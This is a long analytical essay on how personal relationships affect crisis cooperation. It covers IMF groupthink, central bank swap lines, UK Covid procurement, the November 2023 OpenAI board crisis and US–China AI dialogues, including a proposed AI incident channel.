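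Groupthink can affect a whole institution, even when many of its members hardly know each other. In 2011 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office examined why the Fund's staff had given so little warning of the financial crisis. It blamed groupthink and poor communication between departments, among other things. Most of the staff were economists with similar training, who assumed that a major crisis in a rich country was unlikely and that markets would mostly correct themselves. Some held back criticism of powerful member countries because they didn't expect their managers to support them. In 2007, when Iceland's banks were nearly ten times the size of its economy, the Fund reported that the country's medium-term prospects were "enviable".

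Shared training and fear for one's career seem to explain this uniformity better than friendship does, but choosing advisers through personal networks can also produce it. East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reproduces the inquiry's finding that SAGE, the British government's scientific advisory committee, recruited members through existing professional connections and had no systematic way to ensure a broad enough range of expertise. The inquiry still judged SAGE's advice to be of high quality and raised recruitment as a concern about breadth, so the finding suggests a risk of groupthink but doesn't prove that it occurred.

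William Allen raises the same worry about central banks in his review of *Bankers' Trust*. He doubts that they were wise to agree so widely on buying huge quantities of bonds after 2008, and asks whether competition between them might sometimes work better than cooperation.

### Rescue by people nobody elected

Aditi Sahasrabuddhe sees a problem with relying on a small circle of central bankers, even if they are honest, open-minded and right, because voters didn't choose them and can't easily find out what they did. In *Bankers' Trust* she traces central banking's "transparency deficit" to the 1920s, when governors sometimes travelled under false names to meet each other. Political scientists call the wider problem a democratic deficit. Högenauer and Howarth (2019), in *The democratic deficit and European Central Bank crisis monetary policies*, argue that the European Central Bank's decisions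 from 2010 onwards undermined its democratic legitimacy.

The objection is stronger for the swap lines because the Fed was choosing among foreign countries, whose citizens have no say over it. Donald Kohn, its vice chair, recalled that this put the Fed in the "uncomfortable" position of judging other countries' policies. The Fed also let the recipient central banks decide which commercial banks got the dollars. Sahasrabuddhe recounts that Ben Bernanke answered "I don't know" when a congressman asked him which banks had received them.

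She adds that informal rescues may discourage reform. The largest economies can get dollars from the Fed, so they have less reason to build a system that would also serve countries without that access. If personal trust decides who gets help, those countries also depend on relationships they had no part in. But she accepts that central bankers need speed and privacy in a panic, and wants to rethink their independence without taking away their emergency powers.

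Allen replies that "the choice is between improvisation and inaction". Governments approved a procedure in advance when they set up the IMF, but he thinks it is too slow for a panic and expects any new international institution to have the same problem. He argues that central banks have to be free to improvise because no two crises are alike.

Allen's argument is strong against a demand for prior approval of every rescue, but weaker against a demand that central bankers explain their decisions afterwards, which would leave them just as free to improvise. Allen also says that anyone who thinks personal relationships play a very large part in crisis management will worry more about legitimacy. He worries less partly because he thinks relationships matter less, so his reply won't reassure a reader whom Sahasrabuddhe has convinced that trust is important.

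Governments can also settle some questions before a crisis, as the Fed did in 2013 when it made five swap lines permanent. But such arrangements may not last. The Fed's policy committee abolished most of its earlier swap network in 1996, after its vice chair, William McDonough, argued that nothing formal needed to replace it. He spent about a tenth of his time at meetings in Basel and thought the close relationships he formed there already served the same purpose.

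### Records, disclosure and review

Safeguards differ in how much they delay a decision. A board has to approve spending before the money moves, whereas an official needs only a few minutes to write down who recommended a supplier and why she chose it. British guidance already required departments to keep a clear record of their reasons for skipping competition, but the audit office often couldn't find one, according to the Institute for Government's *The government must clean up its act on coronavirus contracts*. Writing a paragraph of explanation probably wouldn't have delayed a shipment of masks.

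Officials can delay disclosure until it is safe. Naming a bank that needs emergency loans might start a run on it, but the reason for secrecy fades within months or years. The Fed publishes transcripts of its policy meetings after about five years, and this practice didn't stop it from setting up swap lines within days in 2008. Records also allow independent checks. Acemoglu and his colleagues could measure connections to Geithner because his diary became public, and the study of insider trading depended on the Treasury's records of what banks had requested.

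Officials who fear being blamed in a later review might act more slowly in the next crisis. The Independent's *Criticism of PPE contract system ‘wholly naive’, Hancock tells Covid inquiry* reports that Matt Hancock, Britain's health secretary in 2020, called criticism of the priority lane "wholly naive" and warned that the inquiry's questions could affect future responses. He was defending his own department, but the risk is real. The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, reduced it by distinguishing haste from favouritism. In her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 Report*, she said that ministers had been right to risk public money to buy quickly, but she condemned the priority lane. Her statement gives officials little reason to hesitate over urgent purchases, but good reason to be cautious about buying from a minister's friend.

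Preparation could remove some of the conflict between speed and fairness. One submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) argued that the government could have used lists of buyers and open agreements with suppliers, which other countries recognise as fast methods for emergencies. The inquiry wants a pool of officials trained in emergency buying, with yearly refresher courses, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*. Nobody has timed these methods against an informal lane in a real emergency. They also cost money in years when nothing goes wrong, and *Boardman Review of Government COVID-19 Procurement* warned the government that very few of its recommendations were free.

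## Testimony and reporting on the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had the legal power to do so, but Altman was better connected than the directors. Within five days he was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

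Much of the evidence comes from texts, emails and depositions made public through a lawsuit by Elon Musk. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused it, Altman and Microsoft of betraying its charitable purpose. In May 2026 an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right about Altman. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 of the documents and warns that the exhibits are a partial record selected to support Musk's case.

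### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a company under the nonprofit that could take investors' money but capped their returns. Microsoft invested about $13 billion over the next few years. Major changes to the company, such as a merger, needed the approval of whoever had contributed most of the investment. Microsoft had contributed 85% in 2019, so it could block such changes. But it had no seat on the nonprofit's board, which chose the chief executive.

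In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were AI policy researcher Helen Toner, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. Altman and Brockman would probably vote no, so dismissing Altman required the votes of all four other members.

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of his sworn testimony from October 2025, he says he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors then left for unrelated reasons. If Sutskever judged the earlier board correctly, Altman's friendships with its members had kept him in his job for a year before the crisis.

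### Why the directors lost trust in Altman

Toner testified that no single act led to Altman's dismissal. She described a "pattern of behavior" involving his candour and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). She and McCauley had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026) reports that the directors also thought Altman had not been open about his interest in an OpenAI investment fund. Altman had told Sutskever that another director wanted Toner to resign, but that director denied saying so. McCauley testified that "we had real doubts" about trusting what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

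Altman blamed the conflict on "misunderstandings" and said he had not been trying to deceive anyone, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He described ChatGPT's launch as a research preview of existing technology and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months, though he conceded that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about the launch. He also said he never received money from the fund and held a formal role in it only temporarily, for tax reasons, according to an entry by Lopatto and Field (2026) on the same live blog.

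The directors relied heavily on a 52-page memo by Sutskever, which accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever testified that he fully believed what she told him and did not check it with the other people involved. He said he has since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He did not show the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

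Two days after the dismissal, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, gave colleagues a less flattering account of Sutskever's motives in an email that *Why Sam Altman was fired* reproduces. He wrote that Sutskever resented the computing power going to products and had taken it badly when Altman promoted a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, to lead major research. Sutskever's memo instead describes the same episode as a case of Altman telling him and Pachocki conflicting things. Scott had heard of the dismissal only minutes before it happened, so his account was second-hand, and he had clearly taken Altman's side.

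The new board later hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The board's chair, Bret Taylor, said the old directors had "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

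OpenAI didn't publish the full report. The two directors who oversaw the review, Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, and the summary includes findings unwelcome to each side. The summary is also consistent with a public statement on 20 November by Emmett Shear, the old board's choice of chief executive, that the board had not dismissed Altman over a specific disagreement on safety (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Still, the directors saw a link to safety, since McCauley thought oversight would matter more as AI became more powerful.

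### From Friday to Wednesday

On the night of Thursday 16 November, the four directors told Murati that they were dismissing Altman and making her interim chief executive. On Friday she phoned Scott and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman at noon. Scott wrote that she sounded "like she had been run over by a truck".

The directors told Altman that he had not been consistently candid and, by his account, refused to say more. He recalls warning them that announcing his firing in a blog post would cause chaos, and being told it was too late to stop. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours. By that night Pachocki and a few other researchers had resigned too, and many more were telling Altman they would follow.

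At 7:42 on Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had an idea. By 8:25 that evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his team. That weekend the directors also spoke to the leaders of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. The talks ended almost at once, and Sutskever remembers practical obstacles as the reason.

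Negotiations over Altman's return failed on Sunday, even though Murati had moved to rehire him. In *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Field (2026) describes 78 texts that Murati and Altman exchanged over 14 hours, starting early that evening. At about 2:30 a.m. Altman asked how things were going, and she answered, "Directionally very bad." The directors announced that they stood by their decision and replaced Murati with Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Nadella said publicly that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

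On Monday employees sent the board a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Murati's name came first, and more than 750 people signed within days. Sutskever also signed and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal, as Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported that Monday morning.

On Tuesday Altman and three Microsoft executives discussed possible new directors by text. In the unredacted copy in GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’*, Scott rejects Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. Nadella testified that he objected to her and one other candidate because of their links to Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought Summers was "too risky", but Altman was willing to accept him. OpenAI announced the agreement that night.

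By Wednesday 22 November, Altman was chief executive again but not a director, and he faced an internal investigation. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, while D'Angelo kept his and served with Taylor and Summers.

### The ties each side could use

| | Altman | The directors |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Resignations from Friday; the letter on Monday | Sutskever's standing among researchers, until he signed the letter |
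| Executives | Brockman left with him on Friday; Murati was working for his return by Sunday | Murati's evidence before the dismissal, but not her public support afterwards |
| Microsoft and other investors | Nadella, from Saturday morning; a job offer on Sunday; advice on directors on Tuesday | No consultation before the dismissal |
| Rival companies | None needed | Anthropic's leaders, for one brief round of talks |

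Altman's relationship with Nadella dated from 2016, when they began working on OpenAI's first deal with Microsoft. It helped them get in touch very quickly, but it's less clear that it changed what Microsoft did. Nadella testified that hiring Altman "was definitely not my preferred thing" but that the worst outcome would have been for the team to join a competitor. A chief executive with $13 billion at stake would have wanted to keep those researchers together even if he had never met Altman.

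The relationship probably mattered more on Tuesday, when Altman asked Microsoft's executives whom they would accept as directors. Nadella says that Altman started these discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Microsoft seems to have had more success blocking candidates than getting them appointed. It proposed 14 people, Lopatto (2026) reports, and only one of them, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, joined the board, in March 2024.

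By comparison, the directors hardly knew one another. Sutskever had seen little of Toner or McCauley in 2023. In October, he at one point supported asking Toner to leave the board after she published an article that he remembered as praising Anthropic. Their alliance was an emergent tie only weeks old, and it lasted three days under pressure.

The directors who had removed Altman split over how much damage to OpenAI they would accept, which they seem not to have settled beforehand. Executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would go against its mission. Sutskever recalls Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but in November 2023 his answer was "definitely 'No'".

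Sutskever and Toner also remember the Anthropic talks differently. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about a merger, that the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and that Toner seemed the most supportive. Toner publicly denied this and denied having arranged the call, according to the Marketing AI Institute. In her testimony, she called one of the options under discussion, which included making Anthropic's Dario Amodei chief executive, "worth considering". Both may be describing the same conversation honestly, since a director can consider a merger without supporting it.

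In the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer traced a connection from Toner to Anthropic through a foundation she had been associated with and a man who had married one of Anthropic's founders. This connection might explain how the two sides got in touch so quickly, but it doesn't show who called whom. The contact produced nothing the directors could use.

### Four explanations for the reversal

Money is one explanation for the staff revolt. Newspapers reported that employees were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A collapse would have ended the sale, so even employees who didn't care for Altman had a reason to want him back. Microsoft estimated that hiring the whole team would cost about $25 billion, including pay and unvested shares. That averages at most about $33 million for each of the more than 750 employees, though it would have been divided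 very unevenly.

But the researchers who resigned on Friday night put that money at risk before Microsoft had offered them anything. Sutskever also testified that he wasn't worried about losing his own shares. Neither fact is much evidence of the motives of the hundreds who signed on Monday, and people who sign a letter about a mission because of a share sale rarely admit it.

Employees were already telling Altman on Friday that they would leave, so Microsoft's later offer did not start the revolt, but it did make leaving much less costly. On Friday, quitting meant giving up a salary and perhaps a fortune. By Monday, employees who quit could expect to do the same work with the same colleagues at Microsoft, which gave the directors more reason to believe the threat.

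The third explanation is that the directors never gave anyone a convincing reason for firing Altman. Nadella said he got no explanation more specific than the public statement, and called the board's handling of the firing "amateur city". WilmerHale found that the directors acted hastily, without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. Murati testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). The staff letter also objected to the process.

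Murati's actions are hard to reconcile with this explanation. She signed first, even though she had supplied much of the evidence and had told Altman that night that the directors had taken her through all their reasons. More detail might have persuaded employees who had seen none of the evidence, but the directors could hardly have published it without exposing her as its source.

The people who had helped bring about the dismissal were divided. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". According to Toner, Murati didn't want to stay on as interim chief executive unless the board could legitimise its decision, while Toner thought only Murati could do that, by telling staff what she had told the directors.

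Murati says her concerns were entirely about management and that she wanted Altman to lead more clearly. The written list of complaints she gave him in September 2022 supports her account. Her complaints did not necessarily mean she had agreed to help remove him, and the directors may have read more commitment into her screenshots than she offered.

Sutskever says he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed. With Altman and Brockman off the board, the other directors still had three of the four votes without him, but he was the only remaining director who worked at OpenAI. Early on Monday Murati texted Scott that the board was close to resigning. He asked, "For real this time?", and she pointed to Sutskever's signature. Her texts are better evidence than anyone's later testimony, because she wrote them while the outcome was still undecided.

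The order of events suggests that the directors lost the staff's support on Friday, when nobody the researchers trusted would defend the decision. Microsoft's offer and Sutskever's signature then seem to have made the directors' position very hard to maintain. The share sale may have added many names to the letter, but the revolt had begun without it.

### Whether better relationships would have changed the outcome

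The directors badly misjudged how employees would react. A lawyer read to Sutskever from Keach Hagey's Wall Street Journal article on the dismissal, which said he had expected employees to cheer. He corrected this, saying he had expected them not to "feel strongly either way". He had co-founded the company and worked with its staff for years, so knowing them well did not by itself prevent the mistake.

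Sutskever's memo named several colleagues whom the directors could consult, but he knew of nobody who had done so. By talking to them, the directors would have tested Murati's claims and probably learned how loyal the researchers were to Altman. They would also have risked a leak, which Sutskever feared so much that he sent the memo by disappearing email. Directors whom three or four senior researchers already trusted could have asked them with less risk. This is the episode's strongest argument for building relationships in advance, although what the directors learned might have persuaded them to keep Altman, or to wait until they had a successor whom staff would accept.

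Calling Nadella earlier would probably have helped the directors less, because he wanted the team to stay together and could easily have warned Altman. But he would have had much less reason to offer Altman a place at Microsoft if Murati and Pachocki had been willing to stay at OpenAI. Microsoft's behaviour depended on what the staff did, so the directors needed allies inside OpenAI more than at Microsoft.

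The directors' formal authority gave them some power even without money or staff. Microsoft couldn't vote them out, and Murati told Altman that they didn't care if everyone quit. They could have kept him out for as long as they were willing to let the company lose its staff, but they couldn't make anyone stay, and the nonprofit had nothing close to $25 billion to outbid Microsoft.

The directors also won concessions in return for giving way. Altman came back without his board seat and under investigation, and one of the directors who had dismissed him stayed on the board. He complained to Microsoft's executives that the arrangement was "bullshit" but said he wanted to save the company. The directors had used their authority to get these terms, but the terms did not last long. In March 2024, after the WilmerHale review, the new board expressed full confidence in Altman and restored his seat.

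## The record so far of US–China dialogues on AI

In an emergency over AI, American and Chinese officials would have to deal with a rival government across a time difference of 12 or 13 hours. Experts from the two countries have met unofficially for years, partly to make such dealings easier, and since 2024 the governments have also held talks.

### What unofficial talks achieved in the Cold War

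Defenders of track-two dialogue usually cite two series of Cold War meetings. The Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where they began in 1957, brought together scientists from both blocs. The Dartmouth conferences, which the magazine editor Norman Cousins started in 1960, did the same for prominent American and Soviet citizens.

One Pugwash idea is fairly easy to trace. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, unmanned stations that could detect secret underground nuclear tests. That December, Khrushchev offered Kennedy three of them on Soviet soil. But the governments couldn't agree on inspections, and their 1963 treaty left out underground tests, which made the stations unnecessary.

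The political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes a stronger case for the scientists' influence in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). From 1964, Americans argued at Pugwash meetings that missile defences would provoke the other side to build more missiles. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected this argument at a summit in 1967, but in 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting such defences. Evangelista gives much of the credit to Soviet scientists who took the argument to their leaders. However, Soviet leaders had other reasons to change their minds, since their own system around Moscow worked badly and the United States had begun building one.

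Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev and urged Kennedy to make the conciliatory speech that preceded the 1963 treaty. Because his own memoir is a main source for this, the account warrants caution.

All of this took months or years, but a Pugwash contact once reached an enemy leader quickly. In 1967 Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, used two Frenchmen he knew through Pugwash to sound out North Vietnam. One of them, Raymond Aubrac, had hosted Ho Chi Minh at his house in 1946, and they saw Ho within days of reaching Hanoi. The old friendship got them the meeting, but the exchange collapsed that October because the American and North Vietnamese governments remained too far apart.

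### The unofficial dialogues on AI

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, former officials who are among its American members, discuss it in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Their Chinese counterparts include Xiao Qian of Tsinghua. Edelman says the dialogue takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Both governments fear that AI could draw them into a war neither wants, or help terrorists make biological weapons.

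He was talking about trust between the governments, so the participants may well trust one another after seven years. But if he is right, any such trust hasn't spread to the people they advise. Shared interest is also a rival explanation for cooperation in any crisis, and here a participant prefers it to the explanation that would give his own work more credit.

Edelman thinks track two is useful because former officials can spend a hundred hours on a question that serving officials have no time for, and governments can disown the results. Neither he nor Hass claims that it produced a particular government decision. Chinese participants have also faced the question of whether track two is "merely talking", which Xiao and three guests, one of them from Alibaba's research institute, discuss in a podcast introduced by CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026).

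The International Dialogues on AI Safety involve scientists more than former diplomats. The best-known participants include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. The group met four times between October 2023 and July 2025. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines, including one against AI systems copying or improving themselves without human approval. In Venice that September they called for international agreements on preparing for AI emergencies. Governments have since moved a little in that direction, but there is no public evidence that the meetings were the reason.

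Chinese agencies, the Asia Society and other participants met in Beijing in August 2026 for the third China–US track 1.5 dialogue, which had AI on its agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. Hass calls them "shambolic" and blames poor preparation, which left the two sides expecting different things. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame a mismatch between the delegations. The Americans sent technical experts under Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. The Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted to politics and trade.

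However, Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists two technical agencies, the science ministry and the internet regulator, among those supporting the Chinese side. In its account, Beijing treated the dialogue as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington wanted a specialised discussion of risk. Even if the delegations had been friendlier, they could still have been pursuing different aims.

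In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits this to the Geneva talks. That is possible, since the talks came first, but the United States had already published the same policy in 2022, so the new development was China's agreement to state it too. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the statement was not a formal agreement and that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. They think the governments negotiated when and how to announce the policy, not the policy itself.

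After Geneva, the two governments held no further formal talks on AI risks for over two years. Chhabra left the White House when Biden did, in January 2025, so his successors couldn't draw directly on any acquaintance he had made in Geneva.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The US and China seem to have resumed talks out of fear. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software, and that the company would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call this announcement the turning point. They also report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, so unofficial contact had clear limits even when both sides were worried.

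When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said talks could start within four to eight weeks. In early September, about four months after the summit, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that officials were still preparing for the first talks.

According to a Fudan University analysis that cites Reuters, the trade negotiators took over the AI agenda because they already had a frequent and stable channel. This is the best evidence in the sequence for the value of earlier working relationships. But the trade negotiators also had their leaders' confidence and the authority to bargain, which the technical experts in Geneva may have lacked.

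On Sunday 20 September, in New York, Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" to Vice Premier He Lifeng for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026) notes in *Bessent* that Chinese state media mentioned only issues "relating to AI". The Fudan analysis had expected the trade teams to bring export controls into the talks, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chip controls were not discussed.

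By the following Saturday, six days later and after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments had announced an AI dialogue and an incident channel. Bessent and He knew each other, which may have helped them move this quickly, but they also had a summit that week and needed something to announce, and agreeing that a channel should exist commits neither side to much.

The two governments used different names for AI in their texts, both of which are quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House described a channel for "SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed on the term, but the Chinese text says "AI" throughout. The difference may be only a matter of taste, but it would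 matter if an American official later decided not to report a faulty chatbot because it didn't count as superintelligence.

It is unclear whether the idea came from track two. In May, Xiao had publicly recommended communication mechanisms for AI incidents, and Cai Cuihong, a Fudan scholar, had suggested much the same. This is the most promising case of a participant in the AI dialogues anticipating a government decision. But the Americans made the formal proposal, several American researchers had also been recommending it, and hotlines are an obvious precedent. Showing that the dialogues influenced the decision would take a memo or a witness from inside the Treasury.

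Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, but the disputes over AI chips remained unresolved. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Bessent said in a television interview after the meeting that the leaders had agreed humans should be involved in any major military operation. If China understands the agreement the same way, it goes well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

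### Whether the incident channel works yet

The channel does not appear to be operating. The White House wrote in September that the countries had "established" the dialogue but only "agreed to establish" the channel. A week later, Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, still described the channel as something the US was going to propose. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that Bessent spoke of it as a plan on 10 November. His reported remarks after Shenzhen covered military decisions, chips and trade, but not the channel.

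Nobody outside the two governments knows who would answer an alert. Bessent said a "serious incident" involving either side's models would trigger one, but there is no public definition of "serious". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on staffing, thresholds or what the recipient should do next. As of 17 November, the governments hadn't given a date for the next round of the dialogue, which was due that month.

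They may have settled some of this in private, since governments don't usually publish the working details of a hotline. But the delay qualifies the example of the six days in September. Leaders on good terms can announce a channel in a week, but the people who have to run it need much longer. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* similarly argues that without agencies that can evaluate models and set thresholds, leaders' approval gives only "a channel rather than a process".

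### The Chinese ship

Two days before Bessent's proposal, CNN published a story that seemed to show why the countries needed a channel. Lillis and Cohen (2026) wrote in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that, during the war with Iran that spring, an American intelligence report had wrongly described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

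Schuler (2026) summarises the incident in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard intelligence report format, which made it look like any other report. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials rechecked the intelligence and stopped the operation.

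CNN relied on four anonymous sources, two of whom described the preparations for boarding. The Pentagon didn't respond to CNN's questions, and CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying. Schuler's article repeats CNN's reporting, so it doesn't confirm the story. The story is detailed enough to take seriously, but one source's remark that the episode "almost started a war" is a guess about how China would have reacted to a boarding.

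An incident channel wouldn't have prevented this. A government can report an AI failure only once it knows about it, and the Americans believed they had found nuclear components. When they discovered the error, they called off the boarding themselves. The Shenzhen agreement wouldn't have helped either, because humans were involved at every stage. A channel would have been useful an hour or two later if troops had boarded the ship and Washington had needed to persuade Beijing that a chatbot was to blame. That explanation would have sounded like a poor excuse to anyone who didn't know how such systems fail.

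### Proposals for a standing dialogue

Several researchers want the two governments to practise on small matters first. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren model their proposal on the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet regularly to discuss safety at sea. They conclude from past cases that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit.

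In their dialogue, the two countries would agree on what counts as an AI incident, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, so officers who already discuss ships would deal with an error like the one about the ship.

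The maritime talks are a slightly awkward model, because China cancelled them in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and they resumed only in April 2024. Elmgren and Koh try to address this weakness in a more detailed plan, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They want civilian agencies to run the channel, since military contacts are often the first to be disrupted in a dispute. Participation would be voluntary, and neither side would use the channel to assign blame. They also note that a call on the existing defence phone link requires 48 hours' notice.

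| | Godek and Elmgren | Elmgren and Koh | Announced by the governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Appointed representatives, with specialist subgroups | For example, the State Department and the US AI standards centre; China's foreign ministry and internet regulator | Not stated; the Treasury has led for the United States |
| What triggers an alert | A definition the two sides would work out together | A sudden AI failure or misuse that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response | A "serious incident" |
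| Use between emergencies | Regular exchanges on risks and rules | Regular non-emergency messages | A dialogue on risks and benefits |
| After an alert | Joint consultation and review | Exchange of technical facts | Not stated |

Regular use would create working relationships as a by-product. Two duty officers who exchange a test message every week would at least recognise each other's way of writing, and each would know that the other has the technical staff to understand a report. MacCarthy and Schonander also want frequent contact between technical experts, but they would start with sharing methods for testing models because they think a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines is too ambitious for the next phase.

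### Reaching a decision-maker within hours

If the channel isn't ready when an emergency comes, people like Hass and Xiao might be able to fill in. They could probably reach each other within hours, and Hass presumably still knows people in government, but getting a message to someone who can act on it is harder. Edelman himself says that track two can never claim better access than official talks.

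Suppose a warning has to pass from an American official to an American participant, then to a Chinese participant, a Chinese official and finally a leader. That is four steps. If each has an 80% chance of happening within two hours, the chance that all four happen on time is

$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41.$$

The 80% figure is invented and may be too high, since early afternoon in Washington is the middle of the night in Beijing and professors have nobody on duty overnight. Three separate routes would raise the chance of at least one success to about 79% if they were independent, but they would probably all end at the same few offices. The leader would then have to believe a message that the other government could disown, which is a serious handicap in an emergency even though deniability is useful in a seminar.

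Track-two participants have had more success at giving early warning. Freeman and McFarland recount that in 2020 some of them told the Pentagon that China feared an attack, and officials then had days to respond. Participants might be able to help in the same way during an AI incident that developed over a week, and those who have spent years agreeing on terms could explain technical messages to officials. It would be unwise to count on them in an incident that unfolds in an afternoon. Both groups could easily test how fast they are by agreeing to pass a harmless message to a named official at an unannounced hour and timing the reply.

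## The argument from past crises to transformative AI

The experts in the US–China dialogues are only some of the people who might need to reach one another quickly as transformative AI arrives. The heads of rival AI companies, the officials who oversee them and the outside specialists who test their models may need to as well. The case for getting all of them acquainted now has five steps:

1. The crunch period will leave little time for important decisions.
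2. Those decisions will require several organisations to cooperate.
3. People who already know one another cooperate faster.
4. People can form useful ties now, on purpose.
5. Those people will still hold the right posts when the crunch period comes.

Evidence from past crises mainly helps establish whether personal relationships speed up cooperation and whether people can build them deliberately. It can't show how long the crunch period around transformative AI will last or who will still be in their jobs then.

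### Who makes the argument

Holden Karnofsky (2023), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, advised governments to build relationships with leading AI researchers and organisations, "so that future crises can be handled relatively smoothly". The advice is one line in *How major governments can help with the most important century*, in a list of steps he considered "relatively low-downside", and he offered no evidence for it. His main practical suggestion was that governments gather intelligence on other countries' AI. He was nervous about early regulation because governments find it hard to drop rules that no longer make sense. Relationships carry less of that risk because officials can end them more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

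*The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a 2026 essay on AI policy, argues that what Congress passes after a crisis depends almost entirely on which proposals and relationships already exist and whom lawmakers already trust. It therefore urges AI safety advocates to spend years getting to know congressional staff.

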